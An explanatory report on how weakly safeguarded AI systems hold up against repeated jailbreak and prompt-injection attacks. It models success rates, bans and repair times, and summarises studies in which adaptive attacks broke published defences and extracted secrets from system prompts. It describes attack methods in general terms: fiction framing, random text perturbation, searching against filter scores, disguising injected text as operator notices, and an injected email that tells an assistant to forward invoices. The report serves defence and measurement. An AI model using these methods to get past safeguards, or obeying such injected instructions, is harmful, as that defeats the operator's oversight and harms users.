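# How Hastily Deployed AI Systems Hold Up Under Concentrated Attack

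## Safeguards, attackers and measures of resistance

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that answers requests written in ordinary language. Companies build these models into chatbots, help desks and agents, which are systems that act through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. A model that can explain chemistry to students can also explain parts of bomb-making, and developers do not want to give that help to everyone. They therefore add safeguards, which are measures inside or around the model meant to stop misuse or hijacking.

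People have been finding ways past these safeguards since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, covers models released up to October 2025. In every system it had tested, the institute found an attack that worked across a range of forbidden requests. Systems differ greatly in how much work an attack takes and how long it keeps working, so these measures are usually more useful than whether a system can be broken at all.

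### The layers a request passes through

The first layer of safeguards is the operator's control over who gets an account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical, well-defended assistant whose developer runs "know-your-customer" identity checks like those banks use. This makes it harder for a user who loses an account to come back under another name.

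A user's message may first go through an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that flags or blocks harmful text. If the message passes, the main model receives it together with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions (such as "answer only questions about our products"). Developers train models to give these instructions more weight than the user's words, but nothing outside the model enforces them. CFG, a European think tank, points out that motivated users can get around both system prompts and filters, since developers add them to an already trained model.

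The next safeguard is the model's own refusal training, in which developers use feedback from people or other models to teach it to decline harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this training as the first line of defence, but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the system refused only 14% of a held-out set of attempts to get around its safeguards without classifiers, and over 95% with classifiers on inputs and outputs. The requests in that set had been disguised to avoid refusal, whereas models decline nearly all plainly worded requests for help with weapons.

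An output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. In the same work, the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Refusals on ordinary traffic also rose by 0.38 percentage points, which is a rough guide to the number of false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks).

Limits on an agent's tools add another layer of protection. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* lists network isolation and sandboxing (running software in a closed compartment) among the basic measures for AI systems in use. An assistant that can draft emails but has no means of sending them will not send one, even if it reads malicious instructions to do so. Unlike the classifiers, these limits do not depend on recognising the attack.

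The remaining safeguards take effect after an attack. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer suspends, warns and finally bans users who keep making suspicious requests, and has a person review the worst cases for reporting to the police. The developer also pays for reports of new attacks and retrains the model and its classifiers on them every 24 hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* classes such upkeep as "maintenance safeguards", separate from the measures that keep attackers out of a system and those that stop them once they are in.

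Safeguards are built in many layers because each layer has holes. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) draws the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack that passes through a hole in one slice may be stopped by the next.

A system released in a hurry usually has only two safeguards, refusal training and a system prompt. A company that builds on another firm's model gets refusal training included with it, and an employee can write a system prompt in an afternoon. A classifier needs training data, tuning and extra computation, and monitoring needs staff. In this report, "thin safeguards" means refusal training and a system prompt alone, with no separate filter, no monitoring and nobody assigned to respond to attacks.

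The most advanced models are mostly better protected. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes separate monitors as standard for them by early 2026. But the UK AI Security Institute found that protection depended mainly on how much effort a company had put into it. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, so a very capable model can still be released with weak safeguards.

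### Two kinds of attacker

A jailbreak comes from the user. For example, someone asks a shop's chatbot how to build an explosive device and gets a refusal. He then asks for the same instructions as part of a scene in a novel, and keeps rewording the request until the model answers. Kumari's *Explained* describes other common forms, including obscured spelling and a gradual approach over several exchanges that each look harmless.

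Most jailbreaks work on only one or a few requests. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of them, which makes it far more useful to an attacker, who can reuse it. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a block of text from ChatGPT's early days that users could attach to almost any forbidden question. Researchers define "universal" differently. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the test requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Clymer and colleagues require a mechanical way to rewrite any question so that the model gives the same answer an unrestricted model would. An attack that works on 80% of chemistry questions meets the first definition but not the second.

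In prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider and the victim is the user. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message, from a stranger, contains a line telling the assistant to forward last month's invoices to a certain address. If the assistant complies, the stranger has used it against her without having an account.

When an attack arrives through an email or web page that the system reads, identity checks and bans fall on the account holder, who has done nothing wrong. An input classifier helps only if it also examines that material. Refusal training has limited effect because the malicious instruction can be an ordinary request, such as forwarding an invoice. Protection therefore depends heavily on the limits placed on the agent's tools.

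Terminology varies, which affects how to read published figures. Bengio and colleagues use "prompt injection" for any input designed to circumvent safeguards, including jailbreaks.

### What makes pressure concentrated

A system with a few curious users may go a long time without a serious failure. "Concentrated pressure" means many attempts in a short time by attackers who are skilled, coordinated or automated, and who learn from each failed attempt.

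Attackers have a practically endless supply of things to try, but skilled ones need to search less of it. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and forums, and counted over 100 million valid ways to combine them. They ran 1,000 random combinations against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, and 63 (6%) were universal jailbreaks. An experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks a system with permission, to find its weaknesses) then built 500 combinations by hand from the same parts, and 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks. On Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% of the handmade combinations worked, compared with 2% of the random ones. Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In these tests, the red-teamer succeeded far more often than random search, but only against models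 that random search had also broken.

Coordination lets attackers use each other's discoveries, which they share on forums and chat servers. Providers tend to block the exact wording of a well-known attack, but Timm and colleagues built their collection on the assumption that the idea behind it would still work when reworded. Automation lets attackers make more attempts in the same time. CNAS cites an Anthropic exercise with 198,000 attempts in about 1,700 hours of work, nearly two a minute, which would be hard to keep up by typing.

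Feedback may matter most, because an attacker who can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt can improve step by step. An adaptive attacker changes method in response to the defence, while a weaker one replays a fixed list. Timm and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, because searching against a live target takes too many resources to repeat across thousands of combinations, and they warn that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method that builds a usable signal from a closed model's responses alone, even though a refusal seems to give an attacker little to go on.

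Against thin safeguards all of this goes unopposed. Nobody is counting attempts, so the ten-thousandth costs the attacker no more than the first.

### Five measures of resistance

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that developers have mostly described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. Five measures allow wider comparison, though each leaves something out.

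The attack success rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people often misuse it. Two rates are comparable only if their tests use the same definition of success, the same forbidden requests, and the same assumptions about what the attackers knew and could do. Otherwise, it is like comparing three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one. The rate also depends on how the answers are judged. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against 600 answers that people had labelled and found that it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

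The success rate after *k* attempts changes the unit from attempts to targets. Suppose attackers make *k* attempts at each of *N* forbidden requests. If *S* attempts succeed in all, and *B* of the requests get a harmful answer at least once, then

- success rate per attempt = *S* / (*kN*)
- success rate after *k* attempts = *B* / *N*

A simple probability model shows why the second figure can be many times the first. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who had ten tries at a newly released model succeeded about half the time.

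Expert time to jailbreak is the number of working hours a skilled red-teamer needs to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute needed 10 minutes for one system and over 7 hours for another released six months later. Clymer and colleagues prefer to plot requests fulfilled against hours spent rather than report a single number. They also convert account bans into hours. Testers keep their accounts during the main test but learn when they would have been banned. Each ban adds the time a separate team needed to get past the identity checks.

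Cost per success puts resistance in money. Timm and colleagues break the cost of one universal jailbreak into roughly three factors:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate

The team models an attacker who tries each candidate jailbreak on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and uses about 100 attempts to confirm each one that passes. Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 on chemical weapons this way costs $102, compared with $719 without the quick screen. The search found no universal jailbreak for the same model on biological weapons, and the team is 95% confident that finding one, if one exists, costs more than $14,200. This lower bound depends on how many candidates the team tried as well as on the strength of the defence. For all these figures, the team assumes that the attacker already has its software, and it leaves out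 his wages.

The exposure window is the time between the first working attack and a repair that stops it. It is the hardest of the five to measure because the first successful attacker has no reason to disclose the attack, so in practice the window is measured from when somebody reports the problem. For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the window never closes because the developer cannot repair copies on other people's machines.

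None of these figures measures harm, so a jailbreak that produces rude poems can score the same as one that produces working malware. The industry has therefore begun to draft separate severity scales, such as the one described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

A hypothetical case shows how much measures of resistance can differ for the same system. A garden-supply chain puts a chatbot online with thin safeguards. Testers choose 100 forbidden requests and use a script to try each one 200 times, at half a cent a try. Only 1% of the 20,000 attempts succeed, but those successes cover 80% of the requests. An expert, working separately, needs 30 hours to find a universal jailbreak. After release, another universal jailbreak appears on a forum. Nobody at the company is watching, so it works for three weeks, until the model's supplier happens to update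 the model.

| Measure | Result for the invented chatbot | Impression |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 1% | Strong |
| Success rate after 200 attempts | 80% | Weak |
| Expert time to jailbreak | 30 hours | Strong |
| Cost per answered request | $1.25 | Weak |
| Exposure window | 21 days | Weak |

The company could truthfully advertise the 1% and the 30 hours because the chatbot has many small weaknesses that appear only occasionally, rather than a single large one that is easy to find. A script is well suited to finding these small weaknesses.

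Tests of real systems show a similar split. Timm and colleagues ran their 1,500 fixed combinations against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the summer of 2026 and found no universal jailbreak. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute had found one within six hours in April. OpenAI may have strengthened the model in between, but the difference between fixed attacks and people who adapt their attacks would be enough to explain both results.

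### Why expert hours are not calendar time

The "30 hours" figure measures expert labour, not how long the system will last after release. The calendar time depends on how many people are working. One red-teamer on eight-hour days needs most of a week. If 300 people of equal skill start on release day, together they put in 30 hours every six minutes. They will not succeed in six minutes, because much of the work consists of learning from the last failure and cannot all be done in parallel, but they could quite possibly succeed on the first afternoon.

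Other factors, however, can delay a successful attack. Most people are not experts, and the UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its own staff to develop a comparable attack. Bans also slow real attackers where the operator enforces them. An obscure product may attract no attackers for months, and that time without a successful attack doesn't measure the strength of its safeguards.

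The number of hours needed to break a system also goes out of date. In the institute's 10-minute result, the tester only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public. A system that took 30 hours to break in a test before release may take minutes once the method is on a forum. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues have their hypothetical developer's red team keep attacking after release and search social media and black markets for new methods, as a real attacker would.

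## Why repeated attempts succeed

A single attempt to attack the garden-supply chatbot worked 1% of the time, but 80% of requests succeeded at least once when each was tried 200 times. Basic probability explains most of that gap. It also lets us estimate roughly how much an operator gains from extra layers of defense, account bans and quick repairs, and see what each estimate assumes.

### One request, many attempts

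Suppose every attempt at a forbidden request has the same chance *p* of success, and no attempt affects another. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 0.1%, a single attempt almost always fails. After 1,000 attempts the chance of at least one success is 63%, and after 5,000 it is 99%. The attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, which is 1,000 here. At the pace of the Anthropic exercise mentioned earlier, nearly two attempts a minute, 1,000 attempts take under nine hours. A safeguard that cuts *p* to a tenth makes the attack take ten times as long on average, but doesn't prevent it.

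Repetition can work even when the attacker changes nothing, because chatbots normally choose each word partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests in plain words, without any jailbreak. They first collected one answer per request with the randomness switched off, then 10,000 per request with it on.

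| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Three of these models look almost equally safe on one try (1.0% to 1.6%) but very different after 10,000. Some of the increase may come from errors by the automated judge, since the formula applies to those too. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of requests after 10,000 answers to each. Angell and colleagues list judge errors among their limitations.

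The formula depends on the attempts being independent. Repeating the same text to a model with no sampling randomness mostly produces the same refusal, and *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) found that 500 such repeats gained very little. Making small random changes to the text each time allowed the attack to work even without sampling randomness, because the changes supplied the variation between attempts.

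Adaptive attackers break the assumption of a fixed *p* in the other direction. Their chance of success rises as they go, so a calculation based on their first attempt overestimates the system's strength. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) avoids the assumption by using the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. At each step, the method calculates the share of still-unbroken requests that the next attack strategy breaks. If the first strategy breaks 20 requests out of 100 and the second breaks 10 of the remaining 80, the share still unbroken is 0.8 × 0.875, or 70%. The method works however *p* changes, but it gives no estimate beyond the last strategy tested.

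### Uneven difficulty and the power law

Some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose that half of them have a *p* of 1% and the other half 0.01%. After 1,000 attempts at each, nearly all of the easy half have succeeded but only about 10% of the hard half, which makes 55% overall. The formula would predict 99% if we used the average *p* of about 0.5% for every request. Reaching 99% would actually take about 39,000 attempts per request, compared with the roughly 900 calculated from the average.

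Using the average *p* for every request always overestimates how many requests will succeed after repeated attempts. The easy requests raise the average, but once they have succeeded, further attempts at them add nothing. For the garden-supply chatbot, if *p* had been 1% for every request, 200 attempts at each would have succeeded on 87% of them, rather than 80%.

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues measured this kind of growth on the leading models of the time, all since replaced. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and tried each up to 10,000 times with random changes to spelling and capitals. People reviewed every answer that the automated judge flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form, 41% after 100 altered attempts and 78% after 10,000. The first 100 attempts therefore achieved more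 than the next 9,900. For most models, the attack success rate (ASR) after *N* attempts followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. When the success rate is high, −log(ASR) is close to the share of requests that have not yet succeeded, so each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks that share by about the same factor. If *b* were 0.3, the share would roughly halve each time. The team could use the first 1,000 text attempts to predict the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but the predictions were too low for the models that ended up with the highest rates.

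For any single request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially, much faster than the power law seen across many requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to uneven difficulty. After *k* attempts, most requests whose chance of success per attempt, *p*, is well above 1/*k* have succeeded, while most with *p* well below 1/*k* have not. The share still resisting is therefore roughly the share with *p* below 1/*k*. If that share is proportional to (1/*k*)^*b*, the overall failure rate follows a power law with exponent *b*, even though each request follows an exponential curve. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, a power law arises only when difficulty is distributed this way.

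This also explains an exception in the 2024 data. Success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request to that model succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the total down. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) covers both patterns with one expression. If *P* is the chance that an answer to a given request is safe, the share of requests that have not succeeded after *k* attempts is the average of *P*^*k* across requests. This average falls as a power law when *P* comes arbitrarily close to 1 for enough requests, and eventually falls exponentially when even the hardest request has a *P* clearly below 1.

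A tester who can afford only 100 attempts per request can use this to estimate what 1,000 would do. The obvious approach is to take each request's observed success rate as its *p* and apply the formula. But a request that never succeeded in 100 attempts then gets a *p* of zero and counts as unbreakable. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success chances of all the requests together. They then extrapolate from *n* attempts to a larger number *N*:

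ASR after *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

The exponent α comes from the fitted curve and describes how many very hard requests there are. If half the requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula gives 80% after 1,000 and 92% after 10,000. Under the formula, a larger α means faster growth, though the paper's discussion has this reversed at one point. Across twelve combinations of attack, target and judge, the predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious approach. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini started behind another but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt, so a ranking based on single attempts can mislead.

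This kind of extrapolation still needs some successes. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single Beta curve didn't fit its data, because some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt while a large share never succeeded in 100. It therefore adds a separate group of requests with a *p* of exactly zero. But a test of 100 attempts can't show that such a group exists, because a request with a *p* of 0.1% fails all 100 attempts nine times out of ten and would then probably succeed within the next few thousand.

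A request's *p* also depends on the attack. On a Llama model with a defence called SAGE, *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that random text changes succeeded on 3% of requests after 100 attempts, while a different kind of attack succeeded on 67%. Even innocent rewording can change *p*. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of their requests 25 times each, the chance of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it went from less than one in a million to 19%.

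Skilled attackers can avoid most of the repetition by first finding a better approach. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes to prompts with a second jailbreak technique, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from about 6,000 to 274.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Developers usually test a model on thousands of requests, but users may send it billions. If a million requests arrive each day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model gives one harmful answer a day on average, but a test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly find none.

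Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures before release. They start from each test request's *p*, which they call its elicitation probability. If *n* requests with chances *p*₁ to *p*ₙ each get one answer, then

chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

A few requests with an unusually high *p* often account for most of this risk. A small test probably misses the worst of them, so the method estimates how high *p* will go in a larger set:

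1. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which spreads very small probabilities out so that they are easier to compare.
2. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, the share *S* of test requests that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for events such as record floods, suggests that log *S* is close to a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*, at the top of the range.
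3. Fit the line and extend it. The score that one request in *n* will exceed is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back to a probability.

The team tried this with 100,000 machine-written requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

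To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword. In a smaller test with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any request would have a *p* above 50%, which is accurate enough for a warning but not for a guarantee.

Jones and colleagues assume that later requests resemble the test requests and that attackers don't adapt. Angell and colleagues later used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests to forecast the worst risk in the other 70%, and the forecast was accurate. But they had split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same 309 requests would have appeared in both sets, and the forecast was never tested on a new kind of request.

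In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) measured the chance that a model's reply to a real user message marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. This is a milder failure than a jailbreak, but the worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast based on 250 messages underestimated the worst case among another 2,050 by a factor of about 60.

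Schwarzer and Niekum also show mathematically that the forecast can be badly wrong when the test set lacks a rare kind of input. If one message in a hundred million is of that kind, a test of a million messages will probably contain none, but ten billion messages in use will contain about a hundred. No forecasting formula can fix this if the common messages carry little information about the rare ones. They therefore propose fine-tuning the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. This has worked so far on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

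Attackers make the problem worse because they deliberately look for the rare kinds of input that cause failures, and once somebody finds one, others send it in large numbers. A failure forecast based on ordinary traffic is therefore likely to be too low.

### Layers that fail together

An operator can lower *p* by adding layers. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get through. If one trick passes all three layers, they can all miss the same attacks, and up to 10% get through. At 10%, an attacker has an even chance of success after about 7 attempts, compared with about 690 at 0.1%.

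A small overlap in what the layers miss can remove most of the benefit of layering. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of attacks, and 2% of attacks use a trick that passes all three. If the layers fail independently on the rest, just over 2% of attacks get through, about twenty times as many as with full independence. An operator who tests each layer separately can't detect the overlap, because each layer misses 10% either way.

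Layers are likely to share weaknesses if their developers train them on the same examples of attacks or build them from the same underlying model. Hughes and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this when they ranked requests by how many attempts each one took and compared the rankings between models. For most pairs of models, the correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was only 0.3 to 0.5 between other models and one protected by circuit breaking, a defence that acts on the model's internal states rather than teaching it to refuse. They compared whole models rather than layers of one system, but the results suggest that a second layer adds more when it works differently from the first.

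The multiplication also assumes that the attacker must pass all three layers at once, without learning which one stopped him. If he can tell which one did, and can find a separate trick for each, he needs about ten attempts per layer, or 30 in total instead of 1,000, as long as the three tricks still work when combined. Giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked him makes this approach harder.

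### What bans cost an attacker

Bans leave *p* unchanged but make failed attempts more expensive. If each failed attempt has a chance *c* of getting the account closed, then

average number of accounts needed = 1 + *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*

With a *p* of 0.1% and a *c* of 5%, the attacker needs about 51 accounts on average. He still makes about 1,000 attempts, but only about 20 per account. The value of the ban depends on the price of a new account. If each account requires only an email address that costs ten cents, 51 accounts cost about $5. If each requires an identity document that costs $100 on the black market, they cost $5,100. With thin safeguards, *c* is zero, and the attacker can make all his attempts from one account.

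The calculation treats *c* as fixed, but a careful attacker can make failed attempts look like ordinary questions. If that lowers *c* to 0.5%, he needs only six accounts. An operator can counter this by linking accounts through payment details or devices, so that each replacement costs more than the last.

It also assumes that attackers work alone. If 51 people with one account each share their results, they can do the same work without replacing any banned accounts. Bans also do little against someone who develops an attack on a similar model elsewhere and uses it on the target only once it works.

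### How long a system stays open

Even with layers and bans, some attacks will eventually work, and the exposure window then depends on how quickly the operator repairs them. Suppose working attacks arrive at random at an average rate of λ per day, and each repair takes τ days. The system is open at a given moment if at least one working attack has arrived within the last τ days. For random arrivals, the chance that none has is e^(−λτ), so

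share of time open = 1 − e^(−λτ)

The rate λ is roughly the number of attempts per day times *p*. If *p* is 0.1%, 100 attempts a day produce one working attack every ten days, and 1,000 attempts a day produce one every day. The third column below uses the formula, which assumes that the operator can make any number of repairs at once. The last column is for an operator who can make only one at a time.

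| Working attacks | Time per repair | Open, repairs side by side | Open, one repair at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten days | Five days | 39% | 50% |
| One a day | Five days | 99% | 100% |
| One every ten days | One day | 10% | 10% |
| One a day | One day | 63% | 100% |

A tenfold increase in attempts turns a system that is closed most of the time into one that is almost always open. Cutting the repair time to a fifth has the same effect as cutting *p* to a fifth, because only the product λτ matters. When attacks expose flaws faster than a small team can repair them, the backlog keeps growing and the system never closes.

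The repair time has to include the time before anyone notices the attack, which made up most of the three weeks for the garden-supply chatbot. When repairs take three weeks, one working attack every ten days leaves a system open 88% of the time.

The formula also assumes that repairs hold. Suppose half of them block only the exact wording of an attack, and attackers immediately get around each of these with a variant that needs its own repair. Each original attack then keeps the system open twice as long on average. With one new attack every ten days and repairs that take five days, the share of time the system is open rises from 39% to 63%.

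"Open" here means that at least one person has a working attack. An attack kept private exposes the system to only one person, but the operator may take much longer to find out about it. Posting the attack publicly lets everyone use it at once and gives other attackers ideas for variants, which raises λ, but it may also alert the operator sooner, which shortens τ.

Finally, working attacks rarely arrive at a steady rate, since a new release attracts many people at once. A system that faces 36 working attacks in a year averages about one every ten days. If all 36 arrive in the first week and each takes five days to fix, the system is open to attack for at most 12 days, or 3% of the year, but most of the attackers are trying it during those days.

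## Laboratory tests of defences against attackers who adapt

The calculations above take the attacker's chance of success, *p*, as given. Researchers estimate *p* by attacking a defence in the laboratory, and the estimate depends heavily on whether they wrote the attacks before or after seeing the defence.

In a static test, a developer runs a fixed list of known attacks and counts how many succeed. Suppose the garden-supply company collects 500 jailbreaks from a forum, trains a filter on 400 of them and finds that it blocks all of the other 100. Those 100 probably resemble the first 400, because people on forums copy each other, and nobody wrote them to get past this particular filter. A real attacker whose prompt is blocked will change whatever seems to have triggered the filter. After a few rounds he may be sending text unlike anything on the list, and the test didn't measure how well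 the filter blocks such text.

Lists of known attacks also become outdated, because developers train new models on old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried a well-known attack template on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. The template never worked, but an adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

Some of that gap comes from trying more often. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) separated this from the effect of adapting by testing one attacking model at OpenAI under two conditions, with the same number of tries in each. In the first, every try was independent, while in the second, the model saw the result of each try before making the next. The model succeeded more often when it saw the results, and the advantage was clearest when the number of tries was large.

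### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each one came, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. The team ran this loop with four kinds of attacker:

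- Gradient methods use the target model's internal calculations to find small changes to the text that push it towards the wanted answer. They need access to the model's parameters, and the team found them unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress against the target.
- In the search attack, one language model rewrites the most promising attempts so far and another scores them from 1 to 10, with up to 800 attempts per scenario.
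- In an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, over 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

The team chose the attacks it expected to work best against each defence, so the full set of results can't be used to rank the defences. The most comparable figures come from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles things like email and calendars while an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. The first two columns of results below are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

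| Added defence | Known template succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (prompting) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompting) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
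| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Judged by the static test alone, PIGuard and MELON would have looked equal, at 0%. The test would also have been useless for GPT-5 Mini, because the template failed in every row. Changing the model usually made more difference than adding a defence. Spotlighting seemed to help on GPT-5 Mini, but the team ran the search only once per scenario and warns that results vary a lot between runs.

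In the competition, people attacked ten models and five defences without knowing which model they faced or whether it had a defence. On the 29 scenarios that the search attack also tried, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. However, this compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most submissions failed, and against MELON, at most 2.4% succeeded for any model.

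### Why each family gave way

Prompting defences add instructions or markings to the text that the model reads. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to prevent harmful answers. The first two assume that attacks distract the model from the user's task. Attackers got around them by presenting the malicious action as a step the task required, so emphasising the task didn't stop it. RPO's wording worked against the attacks used to optimise it, but attacks using reinforcement learning got past it 98% of the time. All three defences, like a system prompt, are only text, so they depend on how much weight the model under attack gives them.

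The second family of defences trains the model on examples of attacks. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of about 2% on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%. Attacks generated by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The developers had prepared their training attacks in advance, which taught the models to resist little beyond those patterns. Attackers often succeeded by making their text look as if it came from the system's operator. Training on ready-made attacks had already failed for image classifiers. Generating new attacks against the current version of the classifier throughout training worked better, but protected only against the kinds of attack included.

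Filters are themselves models, so an attacker can search for text that fools both the filter and the main model. Nasr and colleagues gave their search each filter's verdict and confidence score, which made this easier. Many of the successful texts read like routine office notices, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also block real notices. Two of the four filters, Protect AI and PIGuard, already blocked so much legitimate text that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with either in place, compared with 74% without a filter. The team still thinks filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

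The last family of defences depends on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a checking model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. The team used reinforcement learning to find text that let the model pass this test but redefined the task that followed. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions again, they must have come from the material it read. The search found text that caused the malicious action only in the first run, sometimes by chance. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, it succeeded 76% of the time without a description of MELON and 95% with one. A check like this loses much of its value once researchers publish its design.

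### Secrets in a system prompt

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran a narrower but longer test of the same kind of attack. They put three made-up secrets, such as a login token, in a chatbot's system prompt. An attacking program then made ten attempts per round to extract them, for up to 500 rounds, rewriting its best attempts as it went. The team tested nine configurations with over 20,000 attacks.

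Each leak received a score from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret revealed word for word. A defence counted as broken at 0.9. Input screening broke after 39 rounds and written security rules after 49. Marking the user's text as data lasted 84 rounds, and ranking the operator's instructions above the user's lasted 247. Putting the rules at both the start and end of the prompt lasted longest, at 277 rounds, or about 2,770 attacks.

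The scores stayed near zero for most of each campaign and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. After 25 rounds, the worst leak from the longest-lasting defence had scored only 0.05, so a developer who stopped testing then would have thought the defence nearly perfect.

The written rules often failed because the attacker asked the model to use a secret in a task rather than reveal it. Other attacks buried the rules under a large amount of plausible text. It is hard to see how an operator could word a prompt to anticipate every way around its instructions.

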